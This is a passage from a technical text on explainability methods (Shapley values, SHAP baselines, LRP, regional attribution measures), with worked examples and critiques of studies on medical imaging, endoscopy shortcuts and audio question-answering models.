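Under marginal removal, *a* adds 0.5 in either order and *b* adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.25, 0.25). Half of the credit then goes to *b*, which the model never uses. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and *b* changes the conditional value function.

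A watermark can get credit in the same way, as in the earlier case of a network retrained on partial images. If a watermark appears only on pictures of horses and the program hides the horse, a good conditional model will draw a horse beside the watermark.

Marginal removal has a weakness of its own. The model a + 10a(1 − b) gives the same output as f on every input that occurs in the data, because the extra term is zero whenever a and b are equal. Its scores at a = b = 1 are nevertheless very different:

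| Model | Marginal: a, b | Conditional: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| b | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| a + 10a(1 − b) | 3, −2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Marginal removal creates the input a = 1, b = 0, for which this model outputs 11. That output matters only if someone will eventually give the model such an input.

### The debate over marginal and conditional removal

Three papers from 2020 debated this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for marginal removal in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*. They reasoned that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, and that setting one feature to some value does not cause another to change. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, found mathematical problems with using Shapley values to measure importance and argued that fixing them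 adds complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. Lu reports that both papers used a linear model to show that conditional removal can fail to distinguish between correlated features that affect the output differently.

Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, objected that methods that use the training data can credit features the model does not use. They preferred a single explicit baseline. With a baseline of zero, the scores for the copied-feature model f = a are (1, 0). They also noted that the uniqueness of Shapley values does not determine which replacement to use.

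Lu cites Frye and colleagues (2020) and Hooker and colleagues (2021), who argue that random replacement ignores how features depend on one another. A third option is to choose replacements that follow the causal structure of the data. If someone adds the tag because a horse is present, then removing the horse should also affect the tag, but removing the tag should not affect the horse. This requires knowing the causal structure, which people rarely know for photographs.

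The two sides mean different things by "uses". Marginal removal and fixed baselines come closer to measuring reliance, because they change some inputs and keep the others. Conditional removal measures what a feature reveals about the model's output, whether or not the model's computation depends on it. A feature can reveal a lot about the output and little about the true label, since a poor model's output may have little to do with the label.

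In an audit of watermarks, the auditor wants to know how the mark affects the output, so marginal removal or a fixed replacement is the better choice. The auditor still has to check that the effect does not come from strange inputs created by the replacement. Conditional removal is better for finding which parts of the image let a person predict the model's answer.

### Credit for a suppressor

The suppressor from the earlier watermark example makes the choice harder. Suppose the model's inputs are a = z + d and b = d, where z is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the noise d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is f = a − b = z.

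The noise can take two values in a dog photograph, and the scores depend on which one it takes:

| Noise in the photograph | a, b | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = +1 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| d = −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A baseline of zero gives the same scores as marginal removal, because a and b both average zero.

When d = +1, conditional removal gives b no credit, because a = 2 can only come from a dog. When d = −1, a is 0, which could come from a dog with dark noise or a cat with bright noise. Telling them apart requires b, so b receives half of the credit. Conditional removal can therefore give credit to a feature that carries no information about the label on its own.

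Crediting b is right if the claim is that the output relies on b, but the credit is not evidence that b is associated with dogs. The marginal score of b is −1 in one dog photograph and +1 in the other, and its sign shows only whether b is above or below its average. Similarly, a scores zero in the second photograph because it equals its average there, even though the output still changes whenever a does.

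### Credit for a feature that cannot change the output

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue in *The Explanation Game* (2025) that SHAP scores can be misleading even when they are exact. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the output. In one example, a model with four features needs exactly two of them to guarantee its prediction. Those two receive SHAP scores of zero, while the two irrelevant features receive −0.042 and −0.208.

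*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the model outputs 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 for x₂ = 0 and 1.5 for x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), changing x₂ alone doesn't change the output, so only x₁ is relevant.

They treat all values of the missing features as equally likely and independent:

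| Present | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ only | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

If x₁ comes first it adds 0.25, and if it comes last it subtracts 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. The feature x₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes last, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Changing the model's outputs for x₁ = 0 can make the Shapley value of x₂ arbitrarily large while that of x₁ stays at 0.

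A defender of SHAP could answer that x₂ does affect this model, though only when x₁ is 0, and that the Shapley value averages over such cases by design. This is a fair description of the method. But someone who reads a score of zero as "this feature does not matter here" will still draw the wrong conclusion about x₁, the only feature that can change the output by itself. (Létoffé and colleagues also have an example with three features in which the outputs are class labels. Averaging labels such as 0, 1, 4 and 7 has no clear meaning, so the two-feature example, whose outputs are quantities, is the stronger one.)

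The group now blames the value function. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that their earlier results might seem to count against Shapley values as such, but that the fault lies in what SHAP averages. They also consider fixed baselines inadequate. The two-feature example supports them, since the scores change with every replacement:

| Value function | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all values | 0 | 0.25 |
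| Baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 if the features present guarantee the output, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a simple version of their remedy, which builds the value function on the logical test for sufficient features. It gives the answer they want here, but the test is very hard to pass for images. Fixing a dog's face guarantees the class only if no arrangement of the other pixels can change the class, and those arrangements include patterns that no camera would produce. The scores also measure how often a feature completes a guarantee, rather than how much it changes the logit.

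### What the impossibility theorem assumes

In a different formal objection, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of methods, one cannot tell from a feature's score alone whether the output responds to small changes in that feature. The proof depends on the baseline, as a one-pixel example shows.

Suppose a model's only feature is the pixel's brightness, which is 1, the baseline is 0 and the output is 5. The scores must add up to the output minus the baseline output, so the pixel's score is 5 minus the output at brightness 0. A flexible model can output anything at 0 without behaving differently near 1. If the output at 0 is 0, 5 or 8, the score is 5, 0 or −3. In each case, the output near 1 could be flat or steep. Any rule that uses the score to classify a model as "sensitive" or "not sensitive" classifies the flat and steep models the same way, so it is wrong about one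 of them.

The argument extends to many features because, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, these methods score each feature using only its own function. The argument also holds when the baseline output is an average over several baselines. It does require a class of models flexible enough to change away from the input while staying the same near it. Piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks, can do this if they have enough bends.

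The theorem does not apply if, for example, someone knows that the model is linear, because a linear model responds to a given change in the same way everywhere. Even where the theorem applies, if a region is the only player, its score is still exactly the change in output when the baseline content replaces it. This interpretation fails with several players because the Shapley value then averages over coalitions.

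One response is to keep the replacement close to the original value. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise centred on each feature's actual value and measures the change in the output's variance from fixing that feature. In a linear model, a feature with weight w scores −w² times the variance of its noise. Both features in the suppressor model a − b therefore score −1 if the noise has a variance of 1.

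These scores add up to a change in variance instead of a change in output, so the theorem does not cover them as stated. But they have no direction, so a watermark that supports "dog" and one that opposes it can get the same score. The user must also choose how much noise to add, and adding a little noise to a watermark does not show what would happen if the watermark were removed.

### Healthy versions of the same patient

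Healthy tissue is a natural replacement for a lesion in medical images. Geiger and colleagues propose that a baseline should look like a plausible healthy image, resemble the patient's own image and contain no evidence for the disease. They tested this with Integrated Gradients, which works like GradientSHAP with one baseline.

Two kinds of generator produced healthy versions of each image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code, which the program adjusts until the classifier classifies the decoded image as healthy with 99% confidence. A diffusion model adds noise to the image, then removes it while steering towards the healthy class, without using the classifier.

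The test images were 80 pressure maps of the oesophagus (manometry), 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain MRI scans, all with masks that mark the disease. The table gives the average share of the attribution that fell outside the mask.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
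| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The generated baselines do best on manometry and brain MRI, while on chest X-rays the VAE does about as well as blur. Healthy images of other patients help much less, probably because they also differ from the input in anatomy. Even in the best maps, at least 60% of the attribution falls outside the mask.

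These results show that the maps agree better with the doctors' masks, but not that they show what the classifier relies on. Integrated Gradients gives zero to every pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline, so if the healthy version changes only the lesion, all the attribution must fall on the lesion. Geiger and colleagues prove this and treat it as an advantage, but it would hide a shortcut. If a classifier based its decision on a hospital marker in the corner, and the healthy version kept that marker, the map would give the marker zero attribution.

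One of Geiger and colleagues' own checks suggests that this could matter. They took the map made with a black baseline, deleted the scores outside the mask, and then replaced pixels in the image in order of the remaining scores. If the classifiers relied mainly on the marked disease, their confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not on any of the three data sets. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may use information outside the masks or that the edited images may confuse them, but they could not determine which.

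The generated images were also imperfect. Geiger and colleagues measured how far groups of images lie from real healthy ones in the classifier's internal features. For chest X-rays, the distance was 414 for diseased images, 388 for the VAE's healthy versions and 348 for the diffusion model's, against 21 between two groups of real healthy images. The generated X-rays were meant to look healthy, but their distances were much closer to that of the diseased images than to that of the real healthy ones.

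### Removing nodules from lung scans

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, used generated tissue to study the behaviour of a medical model directly. Sybil predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. The players in their Shapley calculation are the lung nodules, the small growths that doctors examine for cancer. The audit works as follows:

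1. Mask each nodule and let a diffusion model fill the gap with healthy-looking tissue.
2. Combine the original and the filled regions into scans with every possible subset of the nodules.
3. Run Sybil on all of these scans and record the logit of its base risk.
4. Compute a score for each nodule and for each pair of nodules.

With four nodules, the calculation takes only 16 runs of Sybil. The program fills the gap left by each nodule once and reuses the result in every coalition. This gives the calculation one fixed baseline for each patient, so a nodule that Sybil did not use would score zero. Conditional removal draws new content for each coalition and would not guarantee a zero score for such a nodule.

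To test whether the fillings looked real, two radiologists examined 40 small cubes of lung, half real and half edited. They classified 57% correctly, which is not significantly different from guessing. Forty cubes are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the edits, and a network may detect traces that a radiologist cannot see.

Sobieski and colleagues also tried four simple fillings, such as the average intensity and a fixed value for lung tissue. The scores varied far more between these four than between five repeated runs of the diffusion model. This is good evidence that the choice of a simple filling matters, but weaker evidence for the diffusion model, because repeated runs of one generator should agree better than four different methods. Comparing several good generators would be a fairer test.

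One study of Sybil concludes that the model's output is close to a sum of separate nodule effects plus effects of pairs. For most scans, the separate effects alone fit almost perfectly. But LUNA25, the larger of the study's two evaluation data sets, has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, or about 1.5 per scan. A scan with one nodule gives only two outputs to fit, with and without the nodule, so the fit would be perfect for any model. With two nodules, adding the pair effect also guarantees a perfect fit, so only scans with three or more nodules test the full claim.

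The results for individual patients do not depend on that claim. Sobieski and colleagues measure reliance directly by comparing the risk Sybil predicts from the original scan with the risk it predicts after all the nodules are removed. In one false alarm, the nodules accounted for 60% of the predicted risk. In a patient with cancer whose risk Sybil badly underestimated, they accounted for 11%. Sybil correctly gave another patient with cancer a high risk, but removing the nodules left it almost unchanged. In many of the LUNA25 cancer cases, the nodules' contribution was near zero.

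The background that remains after removal may contain legitimate evidence, such as emphysema, so a low nodule contribution is not always a fault. But using the generator to replace regions highlighted by Sybil's attention showed that half of one healthy patient's predicted risk depended on two ECG electrodes on the chest, which are clearly unsuitable evidence. Replacing random regions of the lungs had almost no effect, though regions inside the lungs are not an ideal comparison for objects outside the body.

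Sobieski and colleagues also tested the reverse of removal by inserting nodules. They placed 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, about 200,000 insertions in total. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes of the lungs, which medical risk models also treat as higher risk. It responded less to malignant nodules near the lung's outer surface, where the most common type of lung cancer usually arises. Distance from the surface explained only 7% of the variation in response by itself, and 46% once the analysis allowed the effect to differ between nodules.

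### The baseline that LRP implies

LRP runs the network only on the real image, so it creates no unfamiliar inputs. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, but LRP's rules still contain one. LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to each input's value times its weight, which measures every input against zero. In a linear model, its scores equal Shapley values with a baseline of zero. In the copied-feature example, the model f = a gives scores of (1, 0), and the suppressor model gives 2 and −1 for the dog photograph with d = +1.

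Zero here means zero in the input to the first layer. Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training images, so zero represents a medium grey and black pixels have negative values. Black pixels can then receive relevance, while medium grey pixels receive none.

In a deeper network, no real image corresponds to LRP's baseline. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0.5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0, a difference of 0.5, but LRP-0 gives x a relevance of 1. LRP-0 compares the input with zero as if the neuron stayed active and output −0.5 there, whereas the real neuron switches off when x falls to 0.5. Other rules imply other reference points, like the root points described earlier, so a composite of several rules changes its baseline from layer to layer.

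Anyone comparing an LRP map with a SHAP map should at least give SHAP a baseline of zero in the network's own units. If the SHAP program uses black and the LRP program's zero is grey, the maps can differ over a dark region simply because the two programs use different reference colours.

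## Turning a map into a number for one region

An attribution map of a 224 by 224 photograph contains 50,176 scores, but a claim about a watermark usually rests on a single percentage. To get that percentage, someone has to choose the output to explain, draw the region, decide how to treat negative scores and whether to adjust for the region's size, and work out what percentage an uninformative map would give. Two people who choose differently can report 25% and 50% for the same region of the same map. Making these choices before looking at the map is safest, because a region drawn around a bright spot will contain a lot of attribution.

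### Choosing the output and the region

Suppose a network gives a photograph a dog logit of 8 and a cat logit of 6, and a watermark contributes 3 to each. The mark accounts for 38% of the dog logit but contributes nothing to the 2-point difference that makes "dog" the top class. Someone who claims that the mark made the network output "dog" instead of "cat" should therefore explain the difference between the two logits. A single class score is more suitable when the outputs don't compete, as in a chest X-ray model that scores each disease separately.

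The difference also avoids the problem that the zero point of logits is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged but reduce the mark's share of the dog logit from 38% to 17%.

Subtracting the cat map from the dog map can explain the difference between the dog and cat scores, if both maps use the same LRP rules or the same SHAP baseline. The subtraction has to come before any step that drops negative scores or takes absolute values.

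When the model is wrong, the analyst must also choose whether to map the predicted class or the true one. A map for the predicted class shows what supported the mistake, while a map for the true class shows what supported the right answer.

Segmentation models label every pixel, so LRP can start from far more outputs. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues start from the scores of all the pixels that the model assigned to a class, or only some of them, such as those on the wheels of a bus. For object detectors, they explain the class score of one predicted box. The resulting maps often resemble the predicted outline, so a small contribution from the background is easy to miss. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also trace relevance through one channel of the network at a time and score how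 much each channel draws on the background. In a photograph of a horse and a hurdle, a channel that responds to vertical bars put its relevance on the hurdle.

The region can be a box or an exact mask. Boxes are quicker to draw, but a dog lying diagonally may fill only half of its box, and attribution on the grass in the other half then counts as attribution on the dog.

### One map, four percentages

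Let Rₚ be the score of pixel p and G the set of pixels in the region. The region's mass share is

M = Σ eₚ over the pixels in G / Σ eₚ over all pixels

where eₚ depends on the treatment of signs. It can be the score itself (net), the score with negative values set to zero (positive), the size of the negative scores alone (negative), or the size of every score regardless of sign (absolute).

Suppose the positive and negative scores inside a region add up to +3 and −2, those outside add up to +4 and −1, and the region covers 12% of the image.

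| Scores counted | Inside | Outside | Region's share | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 1 | 3 | 25% | On balance, the region supplies a quarter of the attributed output |
| Positive | 3 | 4 | 43% | The region holds 43% of the evidence for the class |
| Negative | 2 | 1 | 67% | The region holds two thirds of the evidence against the class |
| Absolute | 5 | 5 | 50% | The region holds half of all the evidence, for and against |

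The region's share of absolute attribution is about 4.2 times its share of the image area, which supports the claim that attribution is more concentrated there than in the image as a whole.

The net share comes closest to measuring how much the model relies on the region. In a linear model with no bias, setting the region to zero would lower the output from 4 to 3, a fall of exactly 25%. In a deep network, the output could change by any amount, for the reasons given earlier. The net share is also unreliable when the map's total is small. If the scores outside the region were +1 and −1.5, the map would add up to 0.5 and the region's net share would be 200%.

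The absolute share always lies between 0 and 100%, but it mixes support with opposition and depends on how finely the map divides the image. If a map had only two features, the region and everything else, with scores of 1 and 3, the absolute share would be 25% instead of 50%. The share also depends on how the program combines colour channels. A pixel whose red, green and blue scores are +2, −2 and +1 counts as 1 if the program adds the scores first and as 5 if it takes absolute values first.

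Many papers call the mass share "relevance mass accuracy" when the region is a mask of the object or lesion the model is supposed to use. They usually count only positive scores, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did when they compared LRP rules using boxes as the regions. The word "accuracy" is unfortunate because both measures assume that the model relies on the object.

### Allowing for the region's size

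If a region covers a fraction a of the image, a map that spreads its attribution evenly gives that region a fraction a of the total. The table applies the common measures to the positive scores of the worked map.

| Measure | Formula | Worked map | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass share | M | 43% | 12% |
| Relevance density | Σ eₚ over G / number of pixels in G | 0.25 per 1% of the image | 0.07 per 1% of the image |
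| Density ratio | M / a | 3.6 | 1 |
| Outside-inside relevance ratio | mean eₚ outside G / mean eₚ inside G | 0.18 | 1 |
| Pointing game | images with the highest score inside G / all images | unknown | 12%, if the peak falls at random |

If the area is known, the density ratio and the outside-inside ratio can each be calculated from the other, and a higher density ratio means a lower outside-inside ratio. The pointing game is different because it uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each image. In the worked map, that pixel could lie outside the region even though the region has the higher density.

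In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020) extended the outside-inside ratio to negative scores. With all four terms as averages per pixel, and negative scores entered by their size, their version is

(positive outside + negative inside) / (positive inside + negative outside)

For the worked map this gives 0.81, compared with 0.18 for positive scores alone. In their tests on VGG16, including negative scores reversed the ranking of two methods. Guided backpropagation (a method based on gradients) had a better ratio than LRP-αβ with α = 2 when only positive scores were counted (0.43 against 0.52), but a worse one when negative scores were included (1.07 against 0.62).

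The extended ratio assumes that negative relevance belongs outside the object. This assumption suits the method Nam and colleagues propose, which subtracts a constant from the scores of active neurons so that the less important ones become negative. Under ordinary LRP, a negative score means evidence against the class, which can also lie on the object. For example, a husky's wolf-like face may count against "dog".

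### The horse photographs and PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues introduced the outside-inside ratio in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016) to measure how much a classifier uses an object's surroundings. Samek and colleagues report that for a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, most of the relevance for aeroplanes and sheep fell inside the box around the object, while the surroundings played a much larger part for chairs and sofas.

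However, a low ratio doesn't rule out a shortcut in the background. Aeroplanes had little relevance outside the box, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues later found a blue-padding shortcut for aeroplanes. The two studies may have prepared their images differently, but the ratio has this weakness anyway because it averages over everything outside the box. A narrow strip with strong relevance can barely raise the ratio if the rest of a large background has almost none.

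Similarly, an outside-inside ratio could not have picked out the source tag on the horse photographs, because it treats a tag, a fence and a patch of grass as the same background. LRP maps did draw attention to the tag, which the Fisher-vector classifier relied on.

Averaging over a whole class hides such a cue further. If a fifth of horse pictures had the tag, and the tag held half of the positive relevance in those pictures, its average share over all horse pictures would be only 10%. Drawing the region around the suspected cue and averaging only over the pictures that contain it gives a better measure.

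### Regional sums in Alzheimer's scans

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a CNN to tell brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. It classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They computed LRP maps of the Alzheimer's score, used a standard atlas to divide each brain into regions, and compared the regions in three ways:

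- Sum: the total relevance in the region.
- Density: the sum divided by the region's size.
- Gain: the region's relevance divided by the average for the same region in healthy people.

The sum mostly reflected the size of the region. Gain was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which the disease is known to damage.

Böhle and colleagues repeated the analysis with values of β from 0 to 1 in LRP-αβ and compared the ten highest-ranking regions for each value. The lists agreed best for the sum, slightly less well for density, and were relatively unstable for gain, especially when the values of β were large or far apart. They think gain is less stable because a higher β makes the maps sparser and leaves healthy people with very little relevance. For example, a region with a relevance of 10 in patients and 2 in healthy people has a gain of 5, but if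 those values fall to 6 and 0.2, the gain rises to 30.

The stability of the sum is only a weak reason to use it. Region size doesn't depend on β, so large regions will tend to stay at the top of the list even if the relevance within the brain moves around.

Part of the gain also comes from the Alzheimer's score itself. Böhle and colleagues note that healthy people typically scored between 0 and 0.5. Suppose a patient scores 0.9 and a healthy person 0.1. If LRP conserves relevance, the patient's map has nine times as much relevance in total, so every region would show a gain of 9 even if the two maps had the same pattern. Dividing each map by its total first would remove this effect. This effect also weakens their argument that LRP's regional sums separate patients from healthy people better than those of guided backpropagation, because some of that separation follows from conservation alone.

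Böhle and colleagues' better evidence is that, among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (correlation −0.56 with β = 0, weakening to −0.36 with β = 1). This still needs some care because the atlas marks where a structure normally lies in a reference brain. They warn that it matches an individual patient imperfectly, and probably less well if the brain has shrunk.

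### An inset in endoscopy images

Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared the attribution on a suspected shortcut with the shortcut's area. They trained three networks to sort images of the digestive tract into eight classes. Many of the images contain a green inset showing the endoscope's position. The inset appears in 97% of the images of a healthy caecum (the start of the large bowel) and in none of those from the upper digestive tract, so it helps predict the class without showing any disease.

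The inset covered an average of 18.3% of the image in 40 test images. Besides SHAP, the comparison includes Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with their gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for partly hidden images. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers.

| Network | Method | Share on the inset | Share divided by area |
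|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.217 | 1.19 |
| ResNet50 | LIME | 0.242 | 1.32 |
| ResNet50 | SHAP | 0.248 | 1.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.203 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | SHAP | 0.151 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention rollout | 0.239 | 1.31 |

They also blacked out the inset in all 149 test images that had one. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.0% and ViT-B/16's from 93.3% to 89.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. MobileViT-S, a small transformer that was initially the most accurate of the three, fell from 96.6% to 87.2%. It misclassified 14 images that it had classified correctly with the inset visible, and corrected none of its earlier errors.

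Asare and colleagues conclude that attribution on the inset does not show which network depends on the inset, since ResNet50 had more attribution there with most methods but lost less accuracy when the inset was blacked out. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they computed no maps for MobileViT-S, the only network with a clear loss, so the study can't show whether a map would have revealed that network's dependence. The other two networks lost a net 2 and 6 images out of 149, which is too few to rank them. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of reliance, because blacking out the inset could lower a logit substantially without changing the top class.

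The inset's area may be the wrong comparison too. It is the expected share for a map spread evenly over the picture. Asare and colleagues describe it as the expected share for a map that ignores the inset, but such a map would put almost nothing there. Their maps were uneven, and for most classes they concentrated on the tissue in the middle of the picture, away from the inset in the corner. A share of 1.2 times the area could therefore be high for a corner. Researchers could check this by measuring the same corner in similar images without the inset. Researchers in other studies have measured the chance level this way instead of assuming it.

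An even map is too easy a standard for a lesion near the centre, because a fixed central blob did well in the earlier localisation tests. Asare and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell on polyps outlined by a doctor, which covered about 15% of the image. On 500 images, the Grad-CAM share was 0.55 for ResNet50 and 0.58 for ViT-B/16. ResNet50 scored higher in the pointing game, where the highest pixel was on the polyp in 87% of images, compared with 73% for ViT-B/16. The share depended more on the method than on the network. For ResNet50, it was 0.43 with LIME and 0.27 with SHAP, though on a smaller sample of 50 images.

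### The right sound and the wrong answer

A high share on the right evidence doesn't mean the model interprets the evidence correctly. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer questions about sound recordings. The questions asked whether a sound occurs, how often it occurs, or which of two sounds comes first. Morais and colleagues assembled the ten-second recordings themselves, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred.

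They divided each recording into 20 half-second windows and estimated a Shapley value for each window by silencing different combinations of them. The output was the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, with the sign reversed when the model answered "no". A positive value therefore supports the answer the model gave, right or wrong.

The share of attribution on the sound in question was similar across the models, from 0.26 to 0.31, while their accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%. Morais and colleagues call an answer "grounded" if the density ratio for that sound is above 1. By this standard, 67% to 73% of the wrong answers were grounded.

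Random scores would put the ratio above 1 about half the time, so those figures need a comparison. The more informative one is with all the models' answers, which were grounded about as often, between 69% and 73% of the time. Knowing that attribution fell on the right sound therefore barely helped predict whether the answer was right.

In 24% to 39% of all cases, the sound in question received more than its share of attribution but mainly supported the wrong answer. Suppose a dog barks before a door slams, but the model answers "no" when asked whether this happened. If the bark has a large positive score, the model has used the right part of the recording as support for "no". Looking only at absolute values, or only at where the attribution falls, would hide this.

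Changing the recordings gave similar results. When Morais and colleagues removed, repeated or reordered sounds so that the correct answer changed, the most responsive model changed its answer in 46% of cases and the least responsive in 23%.

Their Shapley values are noisy because each estimate uses only about five orderings of the windows. They therefore avoid conclusions about single recordings and do not interpret differences in share below about 0.05 between models. The range from 0.26 to 0.31 is about that size, so it gives no reason to rank the five models.

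### How errors in the number show

**Cancelling signs.** When strong positive and negative scores cancel, a region can have a small net share but a large absolute one, like the 25% and 50% in the worked map. Reporting both shares reveals this. Relevance can also cancel inside the network, before the map is produced, and taking absolute values of the map can't recover it. Nam and colleagues ran LRP once with only positive contributions and once with only negative ones, and found both kinds concentrated on the same parts of a dog. Much of this relevance disappeared in the combined map with α = 2 and β = 1. If a region's relevance drops sharply between β = 0 and β = 1, some of it may have cancelled inside the network.

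A large region gets a large share of the attribution by default. In the worked map, the background covers 88% of the image and holds 57% of the positive attribution. It would be true to report that most of the evidence for the class lies in the background, even though its density ratio is only 0.65. A region's density ratio can't exceed 1/a, where a is the fraction of the image it covers. A region that covers 12% of the image can reach 8.3, while one that covers 60% can reach only 1.7, so comparing the ratios of regions of very different sizes is misleading.

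**Blurred or coarse maps.** The last convolutional grid of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 image, so each position in a Grad-CAM map covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the network relies only on a 20 by 20 pixel logo inside one square, and the map spreads the attribution evenly over that square, the logo's pixels get just 39% of it. One can estimate the largest share a real region could get by taking an artificial map with all its attribution inside the mask, blurring it to the same resolution, and measuring the share that remains inside. Sound recordings have the same problem. Morais and colleagues count a window as part of a sound if at least half of it overlaps the sound, so a bark shorter than a quarter of a second might belong to no window.

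**Relevance just outside the mask.** Filters that detect an edge cover pixels on both sides of it, so the map may put relevance on the background next to an object. In the extreme case of a black logo on a white wall, where black is zero, LRP-0 puts all the relevance from the logo's outline on the surrounding white pixels. A tight mask would then give the logo a share of zero. To check for this, one can widen the mask by a few pixels and measure again. Widening a 40 by 40 mask by 3 pixels on each side adds 32% to its area, so if the share rises from 20% to 45%, much of the attribution lies along the edge. With a blurred map, the share tends to keep rising gradually as the mask grows.

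**Evidence shared by all classes.** A region can have a high share whichever class the map explains, as in the earlier maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, Gu (2022) computed LRP maps on VGG16 for each image's three most likely classes and for ten others chosen at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical. One can check for this by computing the region's share for several other classes. If a watermark has 40% of the map for "dog" and also 40% for "bus" and "teapot", the figure is no evidence that the mark supports "dog" more than the other classes.

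Gu's remedy, contrastive LRP, runs a second backward pass that divides the target class's score evenly among all the other classes. It then subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative values to zero:

R(contrastive) = max(0, R(target) − R(others))

Both passes start with the same amount of relevance, so if LRP conserves it, the difference between their maps sums to zero before the negative values are removed. A region's net share of that difference is then undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. Its share of the finished map covers only the places where the target class has more relevance than the average of the other classes. For a claim about two classes, such as "dog" and "cat", the difference between their logits is easier to interpret.

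## Comparing LRP and SHAP on the same model

Some pairs of explanation methods agree because they do the same arithmetic, and on some models a correct LRP map has to differ from exact Shapley values. Agreement between an LRP map and a SHAP map of the same image is therefore not always a sign that both are right, though people often treat it as one. *XALIGN* (2026), for example, calls agreement across methods a practical indicator of a robust explanation.

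### When the scores have to match

In a linear model, LRP-0 scores equal Shapley values with a baseline of zero. For example, let f = 3a − 2b + 4, with a = 2 and b = 1. LRP-0 gives 6 to a and −2 to b, and leaves 4 for the bias. Adding a raises the output by 6 and adding b lowers it by 2, whichever is added first, so the Shapley values are also 6 and −2. If the baseline for a were 1 instead of 0, its Shapley value would be 3, and the two methods would give a different scores even though both were correct.

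Agreement between methods on a linear model shows little more than that the software works. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* makes this point about SHAP and LIME, which agreed closely on a logistic regression. The study then repeated the comparison on a neural network, where the two methods' rankings of each of the 11 features differed by at most one place. This is better evidence because a neural network does not have to be linear.

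Several methods also coincide on simple ReLU networks. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed that each can be written as an ordinary backward pass with one change. LRP replaces the slope of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP adapts, replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline. If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every activation function's input and output are zero at the baseline, so the two ratios are equal. For an active ReLU, both ratios are 1, which is also its slope.

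GradientSHAP gives the same scores on such a network. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies every neuron's sum by that number, so the same neurons stay active all the way from the baseline to the image. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and its average equals the gradient at the image.

The scores are still not Shapley values. For the earlier neuron ReLU(2a − b), all three methods give 2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. The three maps of this neuron match because the methods do the same calculation.

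The match breaks down in four common situations:

- **A large stabiliser.** The proof by Ancona and colleagues leaves out ε, and *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that LRP-ε no longer equals gradient times input when ε is not zero.
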